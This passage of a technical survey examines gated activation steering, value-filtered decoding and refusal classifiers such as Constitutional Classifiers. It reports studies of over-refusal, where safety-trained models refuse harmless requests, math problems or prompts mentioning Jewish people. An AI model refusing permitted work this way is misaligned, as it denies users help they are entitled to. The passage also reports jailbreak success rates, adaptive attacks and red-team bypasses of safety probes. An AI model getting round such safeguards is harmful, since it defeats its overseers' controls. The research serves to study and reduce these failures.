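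In practice, the matrix doesn't give exactly zero even on the sample. If we add a third harmless activation, $(3, 1.6)$, which lies slightly off the line, the only matrix that sends all three to zero is the zero matrix, which never steers anything. The same problem arises with large samples of real activations. Sheng and colleagues therefore measure how much the sample extends in each direction, using the eigenvalues of $HH^\top$, where the columns of $H$ are the sampled activations. They then treat a chosen percentage of the eigenvalues, starting with the smallest, as zero. In the example, the eigenvalues are about 36.6 and 0.005. Treating the second as zero gives a matrix slightly different from the original, which shifts the three harmless activations by 2% to 7% of the refusal vector.

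CAST and AlphaSteer fail in different ways. CAST adds nothing to any prompt below its threshold, including untested prompts, but a false trigger adds the full steering vector. AlphaSteer is always active and changes almost every activation slightly. Even a small change in the probabilities can change a sampled token, and the rest of the reply then builds on different text. AlphaSteer's null-space constraint applies to activations and does not bound the change in the output distribution, whereas some token filters can bound how often they intervene unnecessarily.

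Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on 100 harmful questions disguised with seven kinds of *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Llama 3.1 resisted 48% of these attacks without steering and 92% with it, while Qwen 2.5 improved from 21% to 97%. Scores on the harmless tasks barely moved. On GSM8K, Qwen went from 96% to 95% and Llama from 81% to 84%. Matching average scores is the weakest standard for unchanged behavior. Llama's gain means that at least three in a hundred of its answers changed, whether from the steering or from random sampling.

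### Gates for each token and each dimension

CAST tests a prompt once and then steers every token equally. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a method first released in December 2025 and known as DSAS, compute a separate strength for each token at each steered layer. The gate is a small classifier with an output between 0 and 1:

$$g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}, \qquad h' = (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h)$$

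Here $T(h)$ is the activation after ordinary steering, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. This gate never closes completely. If $w \cdot h + b$ is $-5$, the program still applies 0.7% of the steering. Another version uses a ReLU function, which is exactly zero for negative inputs, so this gate can close completely and claim (a) holds again.

DSAS also separates two sets of examples that some earlier methods merged. The *target set* contains examples of what steering should produce, such as polite refusals, and the *control set* contains examples of what it should leave unchanged, such as ordinary sentences on other subjects. The control set in effect defines normal behavior by example, although it contained only 32 sentences in the toxicity experiments.

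The three main comparisons used models that continue toxic text. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues limited how much ability the model could lose under each method. *Perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, could fall by at most 3%. Within those limits, a plain steering vector cut the toxicity of Gemma 2 from 18.5% to 4.5%, and adding DSAS cut it to 3.5%. AlphaSteer reached 6.9% and CAST 14.1%, both worse than steering without a gate. CAST kept its MMLU scores here, which suggests that its collapse on math came from a particular gate rather than from gating in general.

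Another experiment steered a model away from bananas. Given the opening "Once upon a time", the unmodified model wrote about an old man with two sons. With a plain steering vector, the model wrote about computer code instead. With DSAS, it wrote about an old man with many children, which is much closer to the original but not the same text.

If the classifier can't separate the two sets, its output stays near 0.5 and the program steers everything at about half strength. To preserve the pass-through property, a gate that can't recognize harmful text should stay closed instead. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this fallback to ordinary steering an advantage of DSAS, but they also describe the safer option of skipping any layer where the classifier's accuracy is too low.

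*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, September 2026) keeps the gates of CAST or DSAS and also selects which dimensions of the activation to change. It excludes in advance every dimension whose values don't clearly differ between toxic and non-toxic examples. Then, at every token, it compares each remaining dimension's value with two bell curves, one fitted to toxic text and one to non-toxic text, and steers the dimension only if the value fits the toxic curve better.

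On Gemma 3, DSAS alone cut toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and DSAS with GAPS cut them to 0.48%, under the same kind of budget. The combination used nearly all of the allowed MMLU loss. On Qwen 3, DSAS alone cut the rate from 6.42% to 4.06%, and adding GAPS cut it to 2.32%. GAPS reduces collateral change by narrowing the intervention once the gate opens, but it doesn't stop CAST from triggering on the wrong prompt.

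The second test assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally common, which causes a problem similar to the one with F1. Suppose a dimension averages 1 on toxic text and −1 on other text, each with a standard deviation of 1. Under equal odds, the test steers the dimension whenever its value is above 0, which happens for 16% of non-toxic tokens. Adjusting the odds for text that is only 1% toxic would raise the cutoff to about 2.3. The test would then steer the dimension on just 0.05% of non-toxic tokens, but also on only 10% of toxic ones. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest adjusting the odds when most text is harmless and leave the details to future work.

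### Steering a fixed share of tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, a paper from November 2026, start from a budget, such as 20% of all tokens, and look for the best tokens to spend it on. Their simpler gate steers the tokens whose activations are least aligned with the desired behavior. The other gate, called CLABS, also takes the recent past into account. It computes the shortfall $e_t$ between the desired and the actual alignment, keeps a running average $\bar e_t$ of recent shortfalls, and steers token $t$ with probability

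$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With the settings in the paper, a lasting shortfall raises the probability by 1.2 times its size, and one that alternates in sign by about 1.02 times. CLABS therefore spends more of the budget on a reply that is drifting away from the target than on one odd word.

The choice of tokens mattered most when only a few were steered. In that case, steering the tokens picked by the two gates changed the model's behavior two to three times as much as steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens. When CLABS steered about half the tokens to make text sound fearful or sad, it achieved roughly 90% of the effect of steering all of them.

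Engineers calibrate the gate to fire on a chosen share of tokens, called the budget, whether or not those tokens need correction. The budget therefore doesn't measure how often the gate fires unnecessarily. On harmless instructions, with a budget of 80%, CLABS raised Gemma 2's perplexity from 23.0 to 26.5, while random steering raised it to 39.9. AI judges slightly preferred the replies steered by CLABS to the unsteered ones, which is good evidence that the replies stayed useful but also shows that they changed. CLABS suits a model that needs constant steering better than one whose normal behavior must stay the same.

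Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the feedback loop is stable for certain values of $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$. The proof assumes that steering a token shifts the next token's alignment by a fixed average amount. Under that assumption, the average shortfall settles at a constant, usually nonzero value instead of growing or oscillating without end. The theorem doesn't cover a real language model's full behavior or whether the text is safe.

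### Barrier conditions on hidden states

BarrierSteer, first released in February 2026, uses the barrier condition from control engineering. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, train a neural network $b(h)$ that should be positive on the activations of safe replies and negative on those of unsafe ones. They treat the change in the activation from one token to the next as the command, and look for the closest change that satisfies the condition:

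$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - (h_t - h_{t-1})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(h_t)^\top u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0$$

The new activation is $h_{t-1} + u^*$, where $u^*$ solves the quadratic program of an ordinary barrier filter and has the same kind of closed-form solution.

A larger $\alpha$ seems to cause more interference, whereas a larger $\gamma$ caused less in the vehicle example. This is because BarrierSteer acts only once $b$ is negative, and outside the safe set a larger constant requires a faster return. When Tran and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1 on Qwen2, refusals of the harmless XSTest questions rose from 28% to 77%, and the MMLU score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

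Both the pass-through branch and the method for finding the smallest correction come from control engineering. Most of the gates in this family have a pass-through branch, as the table shows.

| Method | How often the gate decides | What it adds when it judges the input harmless |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | once per prompt | nothing |
| AlphaSteer | no separate gate | a small vector |
| DSAS, standard | every token | a small fraction of the steering |
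| DSAS, ReLU version | every token | nothing |
| GAPS | every token and dimension | no more than the gate it extends |
| CLABS | every token | nothing at the tokens it skips |
| BarrierSteer | every token | nothing |

If a gate decides at every token, claim (a) holds only if the gate never fires during the reply. Once the program has steered one token, later tokens depend on the changed text, even if the gate never fires again.

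The safety guarantee only partly carries over. Tran and colleagues have to learn the boundary of the safe set from labeled examples, and they state that the guarantee depends on how well the learned barrier captures the intended safety property. They also approximate the model's real dynamics in a way that is meant to hold for one token at a time. Their theorem is therefore about where the activation lies relative to the learned boundary, and it gives no strict guarantee about the text.

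The training labels are a likely source of false triggers because they mark every token of an unsafe reply as unsafe, including an innocent opening such as "Sure, here is". Combining several barriers also adds a small error. Tran and colleagues merge them with a formula whose result never exceeds the lowest barrier value, so the merged barrier can be negative when every separate one is positive. With 14 equal barriers and a smoothing constant of 100, this happens when their shared value is positive but below about 0.026.

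Schneeberger and colleagues could describe their nominal region with polynomials, but nobody has a comparable description of all harmless prompts. Claim (b) therefore depends, for each of these gates, on a classifier and the prompts used to test it.

In Tran and colleagues' experiments, BarrierSteer reduced the success rate of nine known attacks to between 0% and 1.3% on four models. It was less reliable against an attack designed to adapt to the defense, which succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma 2 and 1.6% on Llama 2. Using the same barrier only as a trigger for a fixed steering vector worked much worse, so the improvement came mainly from the tailored correction.

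The effect on normal tasks was small for three of the models. For Qwen2, the MMLU score stayed at 55.7%, but the share of GSM8K math problems it solved fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. A weaker setting of $\alpha$ did not help. Three other steering methods in the comparison also scored between 12% and 13%, so the cause may be the shared setup rather than the barrier.

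## Filtering tokens with a bounded rate of needless interventions

Value-filtered decoding, a method from May 2026, works on tokens instead of activations. Unlike the gates in the previous section, it has a proven limit on how often it intervenes needlessly, measured as the share of safe answers it disturbs.

### Rejecting and redrawing tokens

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define the *value* of an unfinished answer as the probability that it will turn out safe if the base model, the model without the filter, writes the rest. The filter has a threshold $c$ and works in three steps:

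1. The base model draws the next token as usual.
2. The program computes the value of the answer with this token added.
3. If the value is at least $c$, the token stays. Otherwise the program discards it and draws again from the same probabilities.

In the experiments, the program tried up to 40 candidates per token. If all of them failed, it kept the one with the highest value.

A token that passes on the first draw is the same token the base model would have generated. Claim (a) therefore holds by construction, and if every first draw passes, the whole reply is the same as the base model's. To save time, Einbinder and colleagues draw the other candidates only after the first is rejected, so the filter uses no extra random numbers until a token fails.

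Most rival methods instead change the probability of every token. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known version. In Einbinder and colleagues' notation, this version multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the value and $\lambda$ sets the strength, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The invented example below has three possible tokens.

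| Token | Value | Base model | Filter, c = 0.5 | Reweighting, λ = 2 | Reweighting, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 60% | 66.7% | 66.5% | 74.9% |
| B | 0.94 | 30% | 33.3% | 30.7% | 25.1% |
| C | 0.30 | 10% | 0% | 2.8% | 0.01% |

The filter also changes the probabilities, because it redistributes C's 10%. But it replaces only draws of C, and A stays exactly twice as likely as B. Reweighting with $\lambda = 2$ still produces C sometimes. With $\lambda = 10$, C almost disappears, but A becomes three times as likely as B, although both are very likely to lead to a safe answer. If C were not an option at all, the filter would do nothing, while reweighting would still make A more likely relative to B.

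Reweighting can also leave token probabilities unchanged by default if a trigger controls when it runs. The system in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reweights tokens only after a risk detector fires and otherwise uses the model's original probabilities.

Rejecting C raises the chance of a safe answer from 90% to 96.7%. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact and some token always passes, filtering never lowers the chance of a safe answer to any prompt, and that chance never drops below $c$ during the reply. This guarantee is much weaker than soundness, because with $c = 0.5$ half of the answers to a prompt could still be unsafe. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) redraws whole claims that a guardrail model flags. It certifies an upper limit on unsafe output, as scored by that guardrail, but no limit on false triggers.

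### Why the share of disturbed answers has a limit

Suppose the table describes the first token of the reply to some prompt. Out of 1,000 answers from the base model, 900 are safe:

| First token | Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Odds of unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 588 | 12 | 12/588 |
| B | 282 | 18 | 18/282 |
| C | 30 | 70 | 70/30 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 100/900 |

The proof follows the odds in the last column for only the answers that end up safe. Before the first token, the odds are 100/900, or 1/9. After it, the 588 safe answers that start with A have odds of 12/588 each, which add up to 12. The odds add up to 18 for the safe answers that start with B and to 70 for those that start with C. The total over all 900 safe answers is 100, so the average is still 1/9.

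The same cancellation happens at every later token. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is a *martingale*. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

With $c = 0.5$, the filter rejects a token when the odds rise above 1. Odds can't be negative, so if they average 1/9 across safe answers, at most one safe answer in nine can have odds above 1 at any given token. But the filter tests every token, so the proof must limit the share of safe answers whose odds rise above 1 at one or more tokens.

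*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, extends the same limit of one in nine to the whole reply. If we freeze each answer's odds the first time they exceed 1, the odds still average 1/9 across safe answers, just as a gambler can't change the average result of a fair game by choosing when to stop. The odds can therefore exceed 1 at some point in at most one safe answer in nine.

For a prompt that gets a safe answer with probability $p$, the general result is

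$$\text{share of safe answers disturbed} \le \frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Chance of a safe answer | Limit at c = 0.1 | Limit at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| 70% | 4.8% | 42.9% |

The real share can be lower than these upper limits. In the example with $c = 0.5$, the first token disturbs only the 30 safe answers that start with C, or 3.3%.

For a mix of prompts, Einbinder and colleagues average the second fraction over all safe answers. This average equals the overall odds of an unsafe answer, so a chatbot whose answers are 90% safe overall has the same limits of 1.2% and 11.1%. But the limit is much higher for borderline prompts, so users who ask about drugs or computer security may see far more false triggers than average.

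### Calibrating the threshold

The theorem requires exact values, which nobody has, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate them with a small neural network that takes the base model's activations as input. They trained it on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 sampled answers to each. Its estimates were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the part of the answer.

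Errors like these invalidate the martingale argument. Suppose the network gives a value of 0.3 to any answer that mentions a knife, although 98% of those answers are safe. With $c = 0.5$, the filter would disturb every recipe that mentions a knife, and the theorem would not limit how many recipes it disturbs.

Einbinder and colleagues restore control with a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which sets the threshold from examples:

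1. Let the base model answer a set of held-out prompts, and keep only the safe answers.
2. For each safe answer, record the lowest estimated value at any token. The filter would disturb the answer if this number were below $c$.
3. Sort these numbers and choose the highest $c$ that keeps the false-trigger rate at or below a target $\alpha$.

With 99 safe answers and a target of 5%, $c$ is the fifth-lowest number. A new safe answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 answers, so it has a 5% chance of falling below $c$.

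The bound on needless interventions holds however bad the network is. But a bad network makes the filter catch fewer unsafe answers, because it gives some safe answers very low values, so the threshold has to be low enough to let them through.

### What the calibration assumes about future traffic

The ranking argument requires future safe answers to be *exchangeable* with the calibration answers, meaning that nothing about their order or origin makes one group more likely to score low. In practice, the mix of prompts, the base model and its sampling settings must stay the same. Longer replies alone could raise the false-trigger rate, because the filter tests every token.

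*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which calibrates a similar threshold for reasoning problems, proves that the error rate can exceed its target by at most the total variation distance between the old and the new distribution. With a target of 5% and a distance of 0.1, the rate could reach 15%.

Two studies of related methods, which decide when a model should decline to answer, suggest that calibrated thresholds can fail in practice when the data changes. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a standard calibrated threshold exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials after a mild change in the mix of questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found that 14 of 16 thresholds missed the target error rate when moved from one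 dataset to another, in cases where the model's basic error rate was above that target.

Even without any shift, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 safe answers and a target of 5%, the true rate of needless interventions for one set typically lies between about 3% and 7%. With 860 safe answers, roughly the number Einbinder and colleagues had for one dataset, the range is typically 4.3% to 5.7%.

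The guarantee also depends on the judge that labels answers safe or unsafe, which here was another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with written instructions. It had to label an answer unsafe if it contained a slur, even as an example of what not to say, or if it described criminals' tactics in usable detail, even to help people avoid them. So if the filter garbles a useful warning about fraud, that may not count as a false trigger. After revising the instructions to improve agreement, Einbinder and colleagues agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 answers.

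### How much safety the filter adds

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter with three base models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) on prompts from three safety datasets (HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF). The measured false-trigger rate closely followed the target. The table shows results for HH-RLHF, where 84% of the base model's answers were harmless.

| Target false-trigger rate | Answers left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
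|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

The gain from 84% to 93.5% came at a target of 45%. At that rate, the filter needlessly altered about 38 answers in every 100, while harmful answers fell from 16 to between 6 and 7. That is about four needless changes for each harmful answer avoided, on prompts that provoke harmful answers unusually often. The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret, because the judge counted refusing to help with a crime as unhelpful.

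At a target of 5% needless interventions, the filter made no measurable difference to safety, but its trigger seems to have worked. It changed about 17 answers in 100, of which only about 4 can have been safe, so it must have changed most of the 16 unsafe ones. The new versions were apparently unsafe about as often as the answers they replaced. A low threshold rejects only the worst tokens, so a replacement needs to be only slightly better to pass.

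A needless intervention can also make an answer worse. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested legal alternatives. The model with the filter at a target of 25% began with the same words but then described the device.

HenDav's documentation for a released version of the value network, *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, reports a similar trade-off. The calibrated threshold "barely intervenes" and leaves the unsafe rate about the same. HenDav therefore recommends a stricter threshold, which cut unsafe answers from 46.2% to 35.9% on 2,178 prompts but lowered a separate helpfulness score from 0.532 to 0.466. The calibrated limit on false triggers no longer applies at this stricter threshold.

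### Comparison with reweighting

The main comparison included controlled decoding, ARGS and CARDS. ARGS adds a multiple of the value to each candidate token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. CARDS rejects tokens at random, more often when their value is low. All of the methods used the same value network. This probably helped ARGS, because it originally scored unfinished answers with models meant for complete ones. *GenARM* (2024) criticizes that practice as inaccurate.

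The filter's answers were the most similar to the base model's, measured by comparing numerical summaries of their meaning. At a given level of safety, the filter was about as helpful as the other methods or more helpful, except on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it had no advantage. The other methods changed every answer, though this partly reflects how strict the measure is, because the filter reuses the base model's random draws and the other methods don't.

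Einbinder and colleagues tested how well the filter works with a less accurate value network by adding random noise to the network's estimates. The strongest noise was twice as large as the estimates' normal variation within a reply.

| Dataset | Target false-trigger rate | Harmless: base model | Harmless: filter | Harmless: filter, strongest noise | Harmless: controlled decoding, strongest noise |
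|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 87.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% |

The filter beat controlled decoding in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level, including the runs without noise. One reason is that an error in a token's value affects the filter only if it moves the token across the threshold, whereas any error changes the probabilities under reweighting. However, controlled decoding ran at the weakest of the five strengths in the main comparison, while the filter had very high false-trigger targets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a target of 85% left only 12% of answers unchanged. Einbinder and colleagues advise against a target that high.

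## Triggering refusals with classifiers or with training

Steering and token filters alter a reply while the model writes it. Most chatbots can also decline the request, which is a blunter safeguard. Developers can add a separate classifier that blocks or reroutes a conversation, or train the model itself to refuse.

A separate classifier leaves the reply unchanged unless it is triggered, so claim (a) holds by construction. Training a model to refuse has no such guarantee, because it changes weights that the model also uses for normal replies.

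Anthropic uses both classifiers and training to trigger refusals in its Claude Fable 5 model, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5*. In such a product, a classifier that isn't triggered leaves the trained model's behavior unchanged, but that model may already refuse some harmless requests.

### How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

Suppose a model computes a refusal score $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the prompt's activation and $w$ contains two of the model's weights. One training step on a harmful prompt with activation $(4, 1)$ adds $0.1 \times (4, 1)$ to $w$. This raises the harmful prompt's score by $0.1 \times (16 + 1) = 1.7$. It also raises the score of a harmless prompt with activation $(2, 1)$ by $0.1 \times (8 + 1) = 0.9$, although that prompt was never in the training data. Only prompts whose activations are at right angles to the harmful prompt's, such as $(-1,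 4)$, keep exactly the same score.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use a general version of this rule. When a developer trains a model to refuse prompt $x$, the effect on another prompt $x'$ is roughly

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

where $K$ measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts depend on its weights. Harmful prompts and harmless prompts that merely sound harmful had a high $K$ throughout training. Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The models then refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

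Training also affected responses to ordinary prompts. In one small model, the probability of refusing a request such as describing how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. A test that always picks the most probable token would still show a normal answer, but a chatbot that samples its tokens would sometimes refuse.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

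*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version of a separate classifier system. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For example, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to generate training examples for two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the reply and estimated at every token whether the complete reply would be harmful.

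Sharma and colleagues tuned an early prototype to resist attack, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. To reduce refusals, they greatly expanded the list of harmless categories, recalibrated the thresholds and varied the training data more. The improved system, aimed at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations). It cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5% and used 23.7% more compute.

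### The second generation, step by step

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in January 2026. The final version works as follows:

1. While the model writes, a *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations, gives the exchange a score at every token.
2. The program smooths this score over recent tokens.
3. If the smoothed score exceeds a threshold, the program sends the exchange to a costlier classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
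4. The program combines the two scores and refuses only if the result exceeds a second threshold.

The classifier that takes more compute, which Cunningham and colleagues call an *exchange classifier*, reads the reply together with its prompt. The earlier output classifier read only the reply, but some sentences are harmless by themselves and harmful as the answer to a particular question. Used alone, the exchange classifier took about 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so they needed a low-compute way to avoid running it on every exchange.

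The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. Unlike a steering method, the probe only reads the activations, so it doesn't affect the reply.

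Smoothing prevents one odd token from firing the trigger. During training, the program averages the probe's score over 16 tokens. Suppose a score above zero means "harmful", and a harmless reply scores −4 on fifteen tokens and 8 on one. The average is −3.25, so the trigger does not fire. Smoothing also delays correct firings slightly. If a reply turns harmful and its scores jump from −4 to 4, the average rises above zero only at the ninth harmful token. In live use, the program replaces the 16-token average with a running average that needs only one stored number.

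As with BarrierSteer, the training labels mark even the innocent opening of a harmful reply as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each token's training error by $e^{z}$, where $z$ is its smoothed score, so a token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. Training then penalizes the probe almost not at all for treating an innocent opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

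The combined score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.7, so a low classifier score can outweigh a high probe score. Combining them worked better than using either alone, probably because they tend to make different mistakes.

### Why the first stage can fire often

The more compute-intensive classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe flags, so it can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses. The probe therefore needs a threshold low enough to flag nearly all harmful exchanges, even if it also flags many harmless ones.

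Suppose the first stage flags 99% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones. If every flag triggered a refusal, the system would refuse one harmless exchange in twenty. Suppose flagged exchanges instead go to a second stage, which flags 97% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The whole system then detects about 96% of harmful exchanges and refuses only 0.05% of harmless ones. That 0.05% is hard to achieve in practice, because the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are the ones that look most suspicious.

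Anthropic ran the real system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, recording its decisions without acting on them. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 550 and the full system flagged about 5. More than 99% of the probe's escalations would therefore have had no effect on the user except perhaps a short delay.

Other developers use similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a probe followed by a prompted language model for Google's Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI first checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk topic such as biology, and runs a classifier that needs more compute only if it does. Claude Opus 5 also has a probe and a second model, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. These two check files, search results and connected tools, so a document that the user didn't write can trigger the intervention.

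### What the published figures measure

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
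| First-generation design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the computation of a large model. Escalation accounts for only part of the reduction. The system in the third row uses 5.4 times less compute than the one in the second, but a factor of 3 comes from a newer, better-optimized classifier.

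Anthropic's summary also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is an increase in refused conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of flagged queries, and the two figures come from different models, periods and lists of restricted content. Compared with the rebuilt first-generation design, the final system's drop is about 32%. The final system flagged slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones.

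Anthropic's summary describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues measured it on all queries, so it includes harmful exchanges that were correctly flagged. If two of every five flagged exchanges were harmful, the false-trigger rate would be about 0.03%. The 0.05% figure is still an approximate upper limit on the false-trigger rate, because nearly all traffic is harmless.

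That limit applies only to the average user. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which is one reason to have a second stage check its results.

Anthropic paid outside *red-teamers*, who try to break a system so that its developers can fix it. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. They found no *universal jailbreak*, which here means a jailbreak that gets all eight questions answered with half the detail the unguarded model gives.

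This is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the rebuilt first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be roughly 12%. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and much effort, although participants in the program had found none that matched an unguarded model's level of detail.

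### Harmless wording as a cue for refusal

When a model learns to refuse through training, the trigger is somewhere in its weights, and researchers have to infer what sets it off. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (March 2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues trace over-refusal to harmless wording in harmful training examples. One example asks for help making a fake testimonial video. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also contains "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so these phrases can also become cues for refusal.

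Xue and colleagues extracted the cues by asking the language model GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request to keep those events but remove the harmful intent. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then gave each rewritten request to GPT-4o and repeated the extraction if the model declined to answer.

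A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of the cleaned requests, and 71.4% after training on harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Xue and colleagues also rephrased the cleaned requests in three versions, each further from the originals than the last, and the refusal rate fell to 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4%. This decline is the best evidence for the theory, because a model that had become more cautious about everything would refuse all four versions equally often.

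They also examined activations in Llama 2. For each harmless test question, they took the activation at the last token, from layer 15 onward, and found the cleaned requests with the most similar activations. Questions that the model refused were closer to these requests than questions it answered were. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the similarity caused the refusals.

Learned cues probably don't explain every refusal. When the harmless training data consisted of ordinary instructions, the same Llama 3 model refused 96% of grade-school math problems. Those problems share little wording with harmful requests, so a general tendency to refuse seems more likely.

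Words for groups of people can also trigger refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) report in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that Llama 3.1 refused 16% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people. A related model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) observes that over-refusal in most models grows as they become safer. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern within single training runs. But across the 21 open-weight models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.7% and was almost uncorrelated with how often a model complied with harmful requests. One version of Qwen 2.5 had an over-refusal rate of 0.8% and complied with 0.16% of harmful prompts, while the model that refused most still complied with 11.7% of them. Over-refusal therefore seems to depend heavily on how developers train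 a model, and better training can reduce it.

### Two ways to retrain

To remedy this, Xue and colleagues add the cleaned requests to the training data with helpful answers, so that the model learns to distinguish the harmful intent from the wording around it. They used 248 such examples in place of about 22,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows the results for Llama 3, in percent.

| | Before safety training | With ordinary instructions | With cleaned requests |
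|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refused: harmless prompts that sound harmful (OR-Bench, hard set) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Refused: math problems (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refused: database tasks (SQL-1K) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Answered: harmful requests (Sorry-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The remedy nearly eliminated refusals of math problems, but the model still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts. It also answered more harmful requests than the model trained with ordinary instructions. Refusals ended up more common than before training in 16 of 20 cases, which covered four combinations of model and training method on five harmless test sets each. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by keywords, which can count cautious but helpful answers as refusals.

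GOAL, from October 2026, changes the training steps as well as the data. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients of harmful examples, the directions in which those examples change the weights during training, concentrate in a few shared directions, which they call the refusal subspace. For a harmless prompt that sounds harmful, those gradients match a refusal better than a helpful answer, so training on harmful examples tends to push the model toward refusing the prompt.

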